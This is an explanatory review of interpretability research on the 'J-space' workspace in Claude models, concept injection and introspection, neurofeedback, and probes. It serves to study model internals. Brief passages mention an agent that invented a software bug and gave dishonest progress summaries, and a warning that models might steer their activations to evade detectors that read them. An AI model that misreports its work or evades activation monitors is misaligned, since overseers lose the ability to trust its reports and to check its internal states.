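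The contents of the J-space need not match how the model represents the text it is reading. In another test, the model was told to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was Python. The word "Python" rose sharply in the lens, but a separate measure of Python code, with the J-space component removed, hardly changed, although it changed a lot for real Python code. Finding "Python" in the J-space therefore does not show that the model classified the code as Python.

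### Swapping a step in an argument

The best evidence that the J-space does more than prepare words for output comes from words the model never says. When Sonnet 4.5 is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appears in the lens before the model answers "8". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". The "ant" vector makes the model more likely to say "ant", so a later step must have used the new animal to find the number.

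They tried this swap on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The new answer ranked first in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts worked in earlier layers than swapping the answers, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth. This is evidence against the possibility that the "ant" vector already contains some "6", in which case both swaps should work in the same layers.

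A test on a second set of 90 questions compared the J-space component of an intermediate concept with the remainder, as the experiment on reports did. Success in this test meant that the new answer became the most likely one.

| What they swapped | New item in top five when reporting | New answer on top in two-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
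| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The remainder did better in reasoning than in reporting, but most of its effect again depended on the J-space.

When Sonnet 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 in that order. Swapping 42 for 63 made the model answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Swapping 21 for 63 made it answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The effect of a number in the J-space therefore depended on which step it replaced. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to have done the first addition outside the J-space and put only the result there.

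Some concepts are much easier to swap than others. To test whether one lens vector could serve several purposes, Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in 16 kinds of question. A swap from France to China, for example, should change the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. Swaps between countries gave the expected answer in 42 of 48 trials, but swaps between number words never did. Overall, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model might handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them inside it in directions that don't match the lens vectors for number words.

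A training experiment supports the link between what a model could say and how it reasons. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on the reflections, which drew on a set of ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions on 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug. The average dishonesty score of the model's progress summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. On a second test, which used role-plays with hidden deceptive instructions, a similar removal reversed only part of the improvement, so the rest must have had another cause.

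### What a model can do without its J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every position over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Summaries, translations, sonnets and answers to open trivia questions became worse than those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment judgements and finding answers in a passage barely changed. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from its own text.

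Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that survive "automatic", but it is unclear which tasks the label covers. Anthropic's summary for general readers lists recalling simple facts among abilities that do not involve the J-space, yet performance on open trivia questions suffered. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that independence from the J-space could define automatic processing in a language model. Under that definition, automatic tasks would bypass the J-space whatever the experiments had found. They acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space.

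Removing a smaller part of the J-space also changed how models described their own experience. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently about its stream of consciousness, but in more mechanical language. Its language also became more mechanical when it described a person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. The J-space therefore supports vivid language about experience in general, so the change is little evidence of whether the model's descriptions of itself are accurate.

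The intervention on "Spanish" that Hugging Face's explainer describes comes from an experiment with eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model identified the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so a word can be present in the J-space without the task depending on it.

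### Counting the characters in a line

Information about line length, by contrast, controls behaviour but doesn't appear in the J-space at all. To continue text with a fixed line width, a model must track how many characters it has used. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven such passages with three different tasks.

In the first task, the model continued the passage and broke its lines in about the right places, but almost no numbers appeared in the lens. For one passage, replacing any count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties did not move the line break.

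In the second task, the model had to state the length of a line. For the same passage it answered "46", and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions. The same replacement now changed the answer to "65", close to 66, the exact counterpart.

In the third task, the model had to give only the first letter of the number. It answered "F", for "forty-six", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never wrote one. The replacement changed the answer to "S", the first letter of every number in the sixties. Across the eleven passages, the model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial.

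When asked a single question, the model accurately reported the length of the line. It had plainly used this count in the first task, while continuing the text, but no number appeared in the text or the J-space, and changing the J-space made no difference. An investigator who had seen only that task might have concluded that the model could not express the count.

Gurnee and colleagues changed the count in the J-space, which changed the model's report but not the line break. They did not test whether changing the count that controls line breaks also changes the report. The result therefore shows that the model can report the length of the line, but not that it does so by reading the count that controls line breaks. The question may instead have prompted the model to count the line again, in a form suited to an answer.

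The wording of the request also matters. When the model had to count silently while reading, the lens on one 40-character line showed "forty", with 39, 41 and 43 ranked just below it. In a larger test with Opus 4.5, the share of top-ranked numbers that matched the true width ranged from 14 to 56 per cent, depending on the wording of the instruction. Failure on a vague request to work out the column number would therefore be weak evidence that the model would fail on a direct request to count characters.

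The same pattern holds for grammar. When the model continued a passage that called for an adjective, it wrote "unacceptable", and no word for "adjective" appeared in the lens. When it was asked what part of speech came next, such words appeared at three positions, and it answered correctly. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with work by Bogdan and Lindsey, who found that models can store a person's name or traits in two formats, depending on whether the text is currently about that person. When asked directly, the model could use only the information stored in the format for the current person.

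### What the lens can miss

A critic could say that the J-space is linked to report by definition, since the lens selects directions for their effect on output. Gurnee and colleagues accept this in part. The objection is strongest against the swap from "Soccer" to "Rugby", where the new word is also the new answer. It is much weaker against the swap from "spider" to "ant", because the way the lens is built doesn't guarantee that a direction favouring "ant" will produce the number six. It doesn't apply to the result on Spanish, where the same change altered some answers but not others.

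The lens covers only concepts that fit in one token. "Blackmail" takes more than one, so it appears as "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues also tried a template lens, which uses short passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 words. It averages the activations just before each word and contrasts them with the averages for other words. They could use it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and change the nationality the model gave for the composer from Russian to German. They could not do this with the lens vectors for the first fragments of the names. The template lens sometimes showed the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

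A list of words doesn't show how the words relate, even when each word is correct. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a fact about spiders or to a question about them. The oracle lens, another method, trains a second model to describe an activation in short phrases. When Haiku 4.5 read about a painkiller overdose, the phrases included a statement that the dosage was toxic and dangerous. Some of what is outside the J-space may therefore be easy to put into words with a method that allows more than one token.

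The 6 to 7 per cent is a share of variance, so it doesn't measure how much of its knowledge the model can express. Variance measures the size of differences between activations, not how much information they carry. Suppose one part of a vector is always 1 or −1 and another is always 4 or −4, each with equal probability. The first part has 1/17 of the variance, or about 6 per cent, and the second has the rest, but each carries one bit. We also can't conclude from the figure that the other 93 or 94 per cent is inexpressible, because the line count was outside the J-space until someone asked for it.

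The lens finds no readable words in the first third of the model. The early layers may hold nothing that the model could yet put into words, or they may hold such content in a form that the lens cannot read. Some lists in later layers make no sense either, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these are noise or real content.

All four models in the main experiments are Anthropic's own, so outsiders can't repeat those tests on the same weights. Anthropic has released the code and a demonstration on open models. It also invited outside responses, which it published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The response by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open model. Another is by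 Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems might be conscious or have moral status. In earlier work with a similar result, Li and colleagues used the logit lens to find the unspoken middle step in answering a question, and changed the answer by altering that step.

### Monitoring inside and outside the J-space

The line count and the identification of Spanish both describe the text, not the model's own processing, so neither is self-monitoring. Gurnee and colleagues found possible signs of self-monitoring in the J-space after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to act as an assistant.

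In one experiment, researchers told the model not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. The concept still appeared in the lens nearly every time. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93 per cent of trials and "damn" in 82 per cent, compared with 17 and 30 per cent before post-training. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. The model always copied the sentence perfectly, so its output showed no sign of failure.

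These words may still be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure, since a prohibition could evoke the concept of failure whether or not the model complies. One could test this by comparing trials in which the model kept the concept out of its J-space with trials in which it did not, but the model almost never kept it out. Gurnee and colleagues call the interpretation speculative for a related reason, because they have not shown that the failure causes the words.

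In another experiment, researchers asked the model to choose between two outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and began its answer with the option it had previously rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens just after the choice. The model defended the rejected option in 88 per cent of cases and never argued for the one it preferred. If "BUT" marks a conflict between the model's preference and its answer, the model was monitoring a conflict that its text didn't express. When the answer began with a factual error instead, "BUT" did not appear as strongly, and the model usually corrected the error.

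The lens could also miss some monitoring. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 that lower the model's confidence by writing almost entirely into directions that W maps to nearly zero, whereas the lens vectors in the last layers are close to the rows of W. A signal in those directions changes the probabilities of all words without favouring any particular one, so it would have almost no J-space component. An empty J-space would therefore not rule out monitoring in those directions, even if these neurons track only the text.

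The process that determines which information enters the J-space is a more speculative candidate for a self-monitor. The line count appeared there when a question required it and not otherwise, so something in the model responds to what the task requires. Gurnee and colleagues have not identified the mechanism. It would count as a monitor if it evaluated the model's other processing, but it might only respond to words in the question.

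### Comparison with the global workspace

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, holds that the brain has many specialised processors working in parallel and a shared workspace of limited capacity. Information becomes available for report and reasoning when it enters the workspace and reaches many processors at once. Gurnee and colleagues designed many of their experiments around this theory.

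Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of such broadcasting in the model's weights. In the middle layers, the feed-forward networks amplified lens vectors about ten times as strongly as random directions. A small set of attention heads seemed to specialise in copying J-space content between positions. When the researchers switched these heads off, 67 per cent of the top 25 lens tokens stayed in the top 25 in the layers most affected, compared with 86 per cent for the same number of random heads. Switching off the copying heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5 per cent of positions.

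The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed a version of the theory based on neurons, welcomed the findings. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they argue that a conscious machine must be able to make selected information available throughout the system and to monitor itself. They conclude that Claude has the first capacity and shows preliminary signs of the second. Their commentary is not fully independent of the work, because they exchanged drafts with Anthropic, which ran new experiments partly in response to their questions. Dehaene also acknowledges using Claude to help with the first draft of the commentary.

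Their main doubt at first was about ignition, the sudden change in which a stimulus at the threshold of awareness either spreads widely through the brain or fades. Gurnee and colleagues tested for something similar by blending the input vectors of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, the activation was close to one country or the other, even for a 50/50 blend.

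This is weak evidence for a workspace specifically. Activations outside the J-space showed the same switch, slightly later and less sharply. Backour also found in experiments that trained models tend to turn a blend into a single choice, and he could explain this without a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache think ignition has not yet been fully demonstrated.

Capacity is also difficult to compare. The J-space holds about 25 lens vectors at a time, whereas most estimates for human working memory are three or four items, but many of those vectors represent related ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, about six of the words were present at once across all the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When the list contained animals, nearly the whole set of 80 was present after the model had read only the first few. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the contents of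 the J-space form a single state of mind with many facets.

The model had a milder form of the difficulty people have in doing two demanding things at once. It could hold two unrelated concepts while copying a sentence. But when one task was arithmetic, the answer and the other concept rarely appeared at the same token, and the answer reached the top of the lens in 72 per cent of trials instead of 95.

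In one of the tests that Dehaene and Naccache proposed, the model read a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, which implies France without naming it. The model then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the lens vector for "France" from the earlier workspace layers did not stop the model from naming France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. The early representation seems to help the model hold back an answer, which is a form of control rather than report.

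The largest structural difference between the brain and a transformer is recurrence. In the brain, signals pass back and forth between regions and can sustain a thought without speech or movement. A transformer has no such loop except through the tokens it writes. Dehaene and Naccache think that the sequence of layers and the loop through the text may partly make up for this. Recurrent processing theory holds that consciousness needs feedback from later to earlier stages, so its supporters would normally rule out consciousness in transformers. Gurnee and colleagues reply that the number of consecutive steps may be what matters, and that a deep network can also provide those steps.

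Dehaene and Naccache also note that Claude has no body and that conversations leave no lasting change in its connections, so it probably lacks a continuous sense of self. They nevertheless treat consciousness as nothing more than the entry of information into a global workspace, and expect the supposed further problem of experience to disappear as the mechanisms become clear. Anthropic claims only that the results bear on access consciousness, and says they do not show that Claude feels anything. Dehaene and Naccache expect some critics to turn the findings against the theory itself, by arguing that if Claude has a global workspace and obviously has no experience, a global workspace cannot be enough for experience. That argument is only as strong as the evidence that Claude has no experience, and none of these experiments tests whether it does.

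## How accurately models detect and describe their own states

The J-space experiments tested which contents a model could put into words, but not whether its account of its own processing is accurate. Sometimes the account is wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. To add 36 and 59, the model used several mechanisms, including one that responds to sums near 92. It gave the right answer, but when asked how, it described steps it had not used and did not mention the mechanism for sums near 92, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) recounts. When asked to multiply 5 by √0.64 and round down, the same model correctly described the steps it had taken.

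In a conversation, the two explanations would sound equally plausible. Training text is full of people explaining how they add, remember and feel, so a model can write a convincing account without using any information about its own states. Even an accurate account may prove little, because a model can correctly call itself a transformer just because training taught it to, as Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To find out whether a report depends on the state it describes, an investigator has to change the state and see whether the report changes too.

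### Concept injection

Lindsey changed the state by adding a known pattern to the residual stream, a technique called concept injection. If h is the activation at some layer, v is a vector that represents a concept and α is the strength of the injection, the new activation is

h′ = h + αv

Lindsey built the vector v for "bread" from the request "Tell me about bread", much like the concept vectors in the J-space experiments. He then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about.

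A "bread" vector also makes the model more likely to say "bread", and once the word is in the text, the model could infer from it that something had happened. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named it correctly. This also excludes cases where a model pushed towards the word "love" might complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love" without having registered anything about its own state. Answering "yes" to a question about unexpected thoughts requires more than a push towards a particular word. Lindsey treats such an answer as only indirect evidence that the model represents its own state, because he did not locate such a representation.

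Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the production models claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but success among the other Claude models didn't closely follow general ability. Base models, which have had no post-training, often claimed to detect injected thoughts when there were none, and did no better than chance overall. Lindsey ran the tests before the release of Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the J-space experiments.

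The failures varied with the strength of the injection. Weak injections usually went undetected. Strong ones dominated the answer. After an injection of "dust", for example, the model reported a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. In one trial where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then said that the ocean was calm, so the concept had affected the output without producing an accurate report.

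Lindsey tested whether injections make a model say "yes" more often in general by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. "Yes" answers did not increase. He also tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought as an excuse to talk about the injected concept, such as bread. When he invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the detection rate was still 18 per cent. The explanation of the set-up did matter. When he left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only two answers in 50 suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

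### Thoughts, text and earlier intentions

An injected concept might affect a model as though the word had appeared in its input. To test this, Lindsey injected an unrelated word while the model read a sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. A judge used the second answer to pick the injected word from a list of ten, so guessing would have scored 10 per cent. Every model scored well above chance at getting both answers right, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Lindsey does not find this very surprising, since different attention heads could retrieve the sentence and the injected word.

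In the experiment most relevant to a system's memory of its own states, Lindsey asked a model for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but inserted a random word, such as "bread", as its answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident. If he had injected the vector for "bread" while the model read the sentence, the model more often said the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector for a different word, or injecting the "bread" vector after the answer, didn't have this effect.

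The visible text was the same with and without the injection, so the model cannot have relied only on rereading it. It must also have used information stored in the key-value cache before the answer, comparing its output with this record of an earlier state. This experiment worked best at a layer just over halfway through the network, whereas the other two worked best about two thirds of the way through. Lindsey takes this as a sign that models have several narrow mechanisms for introspection rather than a single general one.

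Lindsey also tested whether models can control their internal states by telling them to think, or not to think, about a word such as "aquariums" while writing an unrelated sentence. All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it. In Opus 4.1 the representation returned to its normal level by the last layer, but it did not in the older Claude 3 models. The newer model could therefore keep a concept active without it affecting the text, though anyone who read the instruction could have guessed the concept was there.

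### Detecting a change without identifying it

Lindsey's success rate combines detecting an injection with naming it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured detection and naming separately in two large open-weight models, using 821 concepts. The rates in the table are for coherent answers at each model's best layer, averaged over several injection strengths.

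| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injected concept. If the models had partly recognised the concepts, their wrong guesses should have been related to the right answers: an injection of "trumpets" might have led to "violin". Qwen3 gives "apple" a probability of 97 per cent when asked simply to name a word, though the question about injected thoughts did not by itself make "apple" likely.

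Three further experiments separated detection from naming. In the first, Lederman and Mahowald put the injected word into the model's earlier reply, where the model could read it. This raised Qwen3's detection rate by at most 11.4 percentage points, but its rate of correct naming by up to 17.7. In the second, they stopped the injection before the model began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection had been in the middle or later layers. In the third, wrong guesses came about 12 words into an answer, while correct ones came after 15 to 43, depending on the layer. These results suggest that the model first detects that something is unusual, and that continued injection then sometimes pushes it towards the right word. In the J-space experiments, too, adding a concept in the right form was enough to make the model name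 it.

So the monitor's signal may be coarse. In the notation used for the warehouse robot, if s is a state with "bread" injected and t is one with "volcanoes" injected, the detector may give the same signal for both, so that m(s) = m(t). A yes-or-no signal carries at most one bit, whereas picking out one of 821 equally likely concepts takes about 9.7 bits. If a model says that something feels unusual but cannot say what, the detector's signal may contain no more than the report does. This is a simpler explanation than a detailed inner observation that the model can't put into words. The internal state is still rich even if the monitoring is coarse, because the activation contains the "bread" vector.

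Lederman and Mahowald's controls also suggest that raw detection rates probably overstate how well models detect injected thoughts. At many layers, the injected models were as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that they had. Even at a layer where this bias was weak, Qwen3 said in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it gave either of these answers, so a bias towards answering "yes" does not explain the whole effect.

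### How the signal reaches the answer

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues traced part of the detection process in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They describe two groups of features, which are patterns of activity that a separate network has learned to pick out. "Evidence carriers", located just after the injection, respond to disturbances in particular directions. "Gates", in later layers, push the model to answer "no" unless the evidence carriers suppress them.

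When Macar and colleagues injected a concept but returned the main gates to their normal values, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the gates' suppressed values into runs with no injection, the model claimed to detect a thought in up to 25.1 per cent of trials. They also started the model's answer with a claim of detection, so it only had to name the concept. It named the concept correctly in 57.7 per cent of trials, and in 46.2 per cent when the gates were returned to normal, so naming relies largely on a different mechanism from detection.

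Some evidence carriers respond to particular subjects, such as geology when the injected concept is "granite". The gates combine signals from many carriers into something close to a yes-or-no answer. If the carriers count as part of the monitor, the monitoring is richer than the output, because it distinguishes subjects that the answer "yes" does not. If only the gates count, it may be no richer. Many carriers may simply represent the injected subject, as they would if it had come up in conversation, which weakens the case for counting them.

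Another objection is that the concept vectors might merely point in a direction that makes the model say "yes". Macar and colleagues tested pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, injecting the difference between their vectors in both directions. If one direction controlled the answer, the model should have detected at most one injection in each pair, but it detected both in 23.3 per cent of pairs.

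The gates also help to explain why a model may register an injection but answer "no". In trials where the models denied detecting anything, Lederman and Mahowald applied the logit lens to the middle layers and found that the injection had often made "yes" 10 to 1,000 times as likely relative to "no". The later layers reversed this. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues had found a similar effect in a smaller Qwen model (*Latent Introspection*, 2026). They injected a concept only while the model read earlier text, and its most likely answer was "no" with or without the injection. When the prompt explained how a model might access its earlier states, detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent and false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points, so the model was able to report some injections that it had not reported under the original prompt.

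Post-training seems to teach models to detect injections but also to make them less likely to report what they detect. Macar and colleagues tested the published intermediate versions of OLMo. The model could tell trials with an injection from trials without one only after it was trained to prefer some answers over others. Training on good answers alone did not have this effect. But when they removed the direction that leads Gemma 3 to refuse requests, its detection rate at a moderate injection strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and its false alarm rate rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Training a model to deny having thoughts may therefore also make it deny changes that it has detected.

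Even reliable detection might not be self-monitoring in the strict sense. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes a sceptical reading on which a model detects only that something doesn't fit the context, without representing it as a fact about its own processing. In support, it cites evidence that models cannot reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a change to their input. The experiment on earlier intentions is harder to explain this way, because the model has to compare its output with what it was previously disposed to say.

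### Reporting and controlling chosen directions

Concept injection puts a model into an artificial state, whereas Ji-An and colleagues tested whether models could report states that arise normally as they read. They adapted neurofeedback, a method in which people see a measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it. They showed a model a series of sentences, each with a label of 0 or 1 that depended on the model's own activations. The label was 1 when w · h̄ was above a threshold and 0 otherwise, where h̄ is the average activation over the sentence at one layer and w is a chosen direction. The model then had to label a new sentence, learning only from the examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights.

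The sentences described moral and immoral behaviour. One direction, the moral direction, best separated the two kinds in the model's activations. The others were principal components, which are directions at right angles to one another, ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Llama-3.1-8B improved with more examples but fell well short of a theoretical upper limit. It did best on the moral direction, and better on early components than on later ones. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that the directions a model can report span far fewer dimensions than its activations do. This conclusion covers only what the model could learn from examples in a prompt, and training its weights might make more directions reportable.

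In a second task, the model had to imitate one of the labels after seeing up to 256 examples. When it wrote its own sentence, its activations usually moved in the right direction, again most strongly for the moral direction and the early components. When the researchers supplied the sentence, the effect was much smaller but still present, and it fell sharply at the last layer. Ji-An and colleagues warn that a model might use such control to evade a detector that reads its activations.

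Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that neither kind of control requires access to internal states. A model can learn from the text of the examples alone that label 1 goes with kind behaviour. If it then writes a kind sentence, it will have the right activations without having monitored them. Even when the experimenters supply the sentence, the model's activations may reflect a plan to write a kind one. Lindsey raises the same problem and says it also affects his own experiment on "aquariums".

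Aoki and colleagues therefore removed the clues from the text. The model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and got only a score from 0 to 100 after each. In some sessions the score rose with a property of the activations, such as positive sentiment, while in others it fell with that property or was random. They tested four open-weight models on three kinds of sentence at five depths, with two measures of success, for 120 tests in total. The models succeeded in 45, but the effects were all small, at less than half a standard deviation on the internal measure. Of these successes, 24 came from the sentiment sentences, where the activations often became more positive over time whatever the scores rewarded.

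The scores might also produce some of the successes even if the model can't control its activations. If the activations start out slightly positive, sessions that reward positivity begin with higher scores, and high scores may make the activations more positive. A follow-up study, *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026), tested ten models with fixed sentences and found small but significant effects in three. Control appeared stronger when models wrote freely, but the study attributes at least part of this to patterns in the examples.

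These results concern control, and a system can monitor a state without being able to change it. The most direct way to rule out that a model infers its reports from the text is to change its activations while keeping the text the same. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with the neurofeedback reporting task and found that models' reports about which belief was dominant shifted with the activations. The paper calls this evidence preliminary.

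### The dispute over privileged access

People usually know that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, whereas others have to infer it. Philosophers call this privileged access. Researchers disagree about whether a language model needs something similar to count as introspecting. Comsa and Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), propose a "lightweight" definition, under which a report is introspective if it is accurate and the state it describes helped to cause it. One of their examples is a model that correctly judged its own sampling temperature after writing a sentence.

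In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply that this standard is too low. Models told to write a "crazy" sentence tended to report a high temperature whatever the real setting, and models asked for a "factual" sentence tended to report a low one. Other models that read the same text judged the temperature just as well. Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any method a third party could use that takes no more computation. Like usable information, this standard depends on what a particular observer can work out.

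The stricter definition fits this reference's question better, because a report that any reader could have produced from the text adds no information about the model's state. But temperature is a poor test of whether models can report their activations, because the sampling program applies it after the model has produced its logits. The model can learn about the temperature only from the tokens that the program draws. Its one possible advantage over other readers is that it could compare those tokens with the probabilities it had given them.

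Evidence from self-prediction is harder to interpret. Felix Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same behaviour. Song and colleagues found that a model's stated judgements about grammar matched its own probabilities no better than one would expect between two very similar models. As Lindsey interprets the dispute, a model has an advantage because it predicts its behaviour using the same learned concepts that produce it, but this doesn't show that it examines its current state. Similarly, someone may predict a twin's choice of restaurant well because the two have similar tastes.

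Concept injection provides the best evidence against the sceptics' view. Until the model says that it detects a thought, the transcript contains no evidence of an injection, yet the model answers correctly more often than chance. Lederman and Mahowald, who also co-wrote the sceptical paper on temperature, say that Lindsey's experiment demonstrates privileged access. On their own findings, however, the model may have access to little more than the fact that something has changed.

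### Training models to describe themselves

The low success rates partly reflect what models have learned to say. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector on 400 concepts and added it to Gemma 3's activations at every step. On 100 new concepts, the vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and detection with correct naming by 54.7, with no false alarms. They also cite Rivera and Africa, who retrained a model's weights slightly and reached 95.5 per cent detection and 71.2 per cent correct naming on concepts unseen in training. The retrained model also became less likely to refuse harmful requests. Models could therefore often name the injected concept after such training, although a model may learn to repeat the word that an injection makes likely without getting a richer signal from its detector.

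In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to describe computations that had not been injected, including what their internal features represented and how changes to their activations or inputs would affect their answers. A model trained to explain itself did better than other models trained to explain it, which the researchers take as evidence of privileged access. They also found that models explained similar models better than dissimilar ones. The advantage in self-explanation therefore also fits the sceptics' account, since a model is more similar to itself than to any other model. Training also changes the model, so strictly speaking its explanations describe the version from before training.

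*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether a model's explanations become more faithful only because the model gets better at the task. Training on explanations constructed to match the model's own predictions made its explanations more faithful in most settings. Training on the correct answers to the same tasks often improved faithfulness by less than 0.01 points, or reduced it.

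Accuracy after training still doesn't show how a model produces its reports. An intervention might change a state and, by a separate path, change what the model says about it. The report would then be accurate even though the state didn't cause it, a problem Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report simple internal signals whose causal path researchers could check. The components that detect injected concepts also helped the models report signals from their own processing. This suggests the detector has uses outside concept injection, but it doesn't show whether untrained models have privileged access to such signals.

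*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes testing whether a model uses some of the same internal computation to make a decision and to describe it, regardless of what the description says. By this test, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 would count as introspective only if mechanisms that produced the answer, 95, also helped produce the explanation.

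## Information a model holds but leaves out of its answer

Concept injection puts a state into a model and tests whether the model can report it. Researchers can also start from an ordinary question and test whether the model's activations point to a better answer than the one it gives. For this they use a probe, a small classifier that they train on activations. The usual kind multiplies an activation h by a list of weights w, adds a constant b and turns the result into a probability:

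p(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

To train a probe, researchers have the model answer many questions, mark the answers right or wrong, and adjust w and b until the probe predicts the marks. They then test the probe on new questions and compare its predictions with the model's statements, or with the probabilities the model gives to possible answers. If the probe does better, the activations contain usable information that the answer leaves out.

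A common measure of a probe is its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that a probe's AUC depends on which token it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal is strongest at "Hartford". For one Mistral model on trivia questions, the probe's AUC was 0.71 at the last token and 0.85 at the answer, while the best method based on output probabilities had an AUC of 0.75. Orgad and colleagues also found questions on which the probe picked out the right answer although the model usually wrote a wrong one.

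A probe can predict a model's errors with a high AUC across many questions without containing any information about the right answers. It could do this by detecting obscure questions, which models often get wrong.

### Ranking answers that the model does not give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoided this problem by comparing answers to the same question. They define a model's knowledge relative to a scoring method S. For each question, they pair every right answer c with every plausible wrong answer w and calculate

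K = (number of pairs with S(c) > S(w)) / (number of pairs)

One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores from Google's Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
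| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
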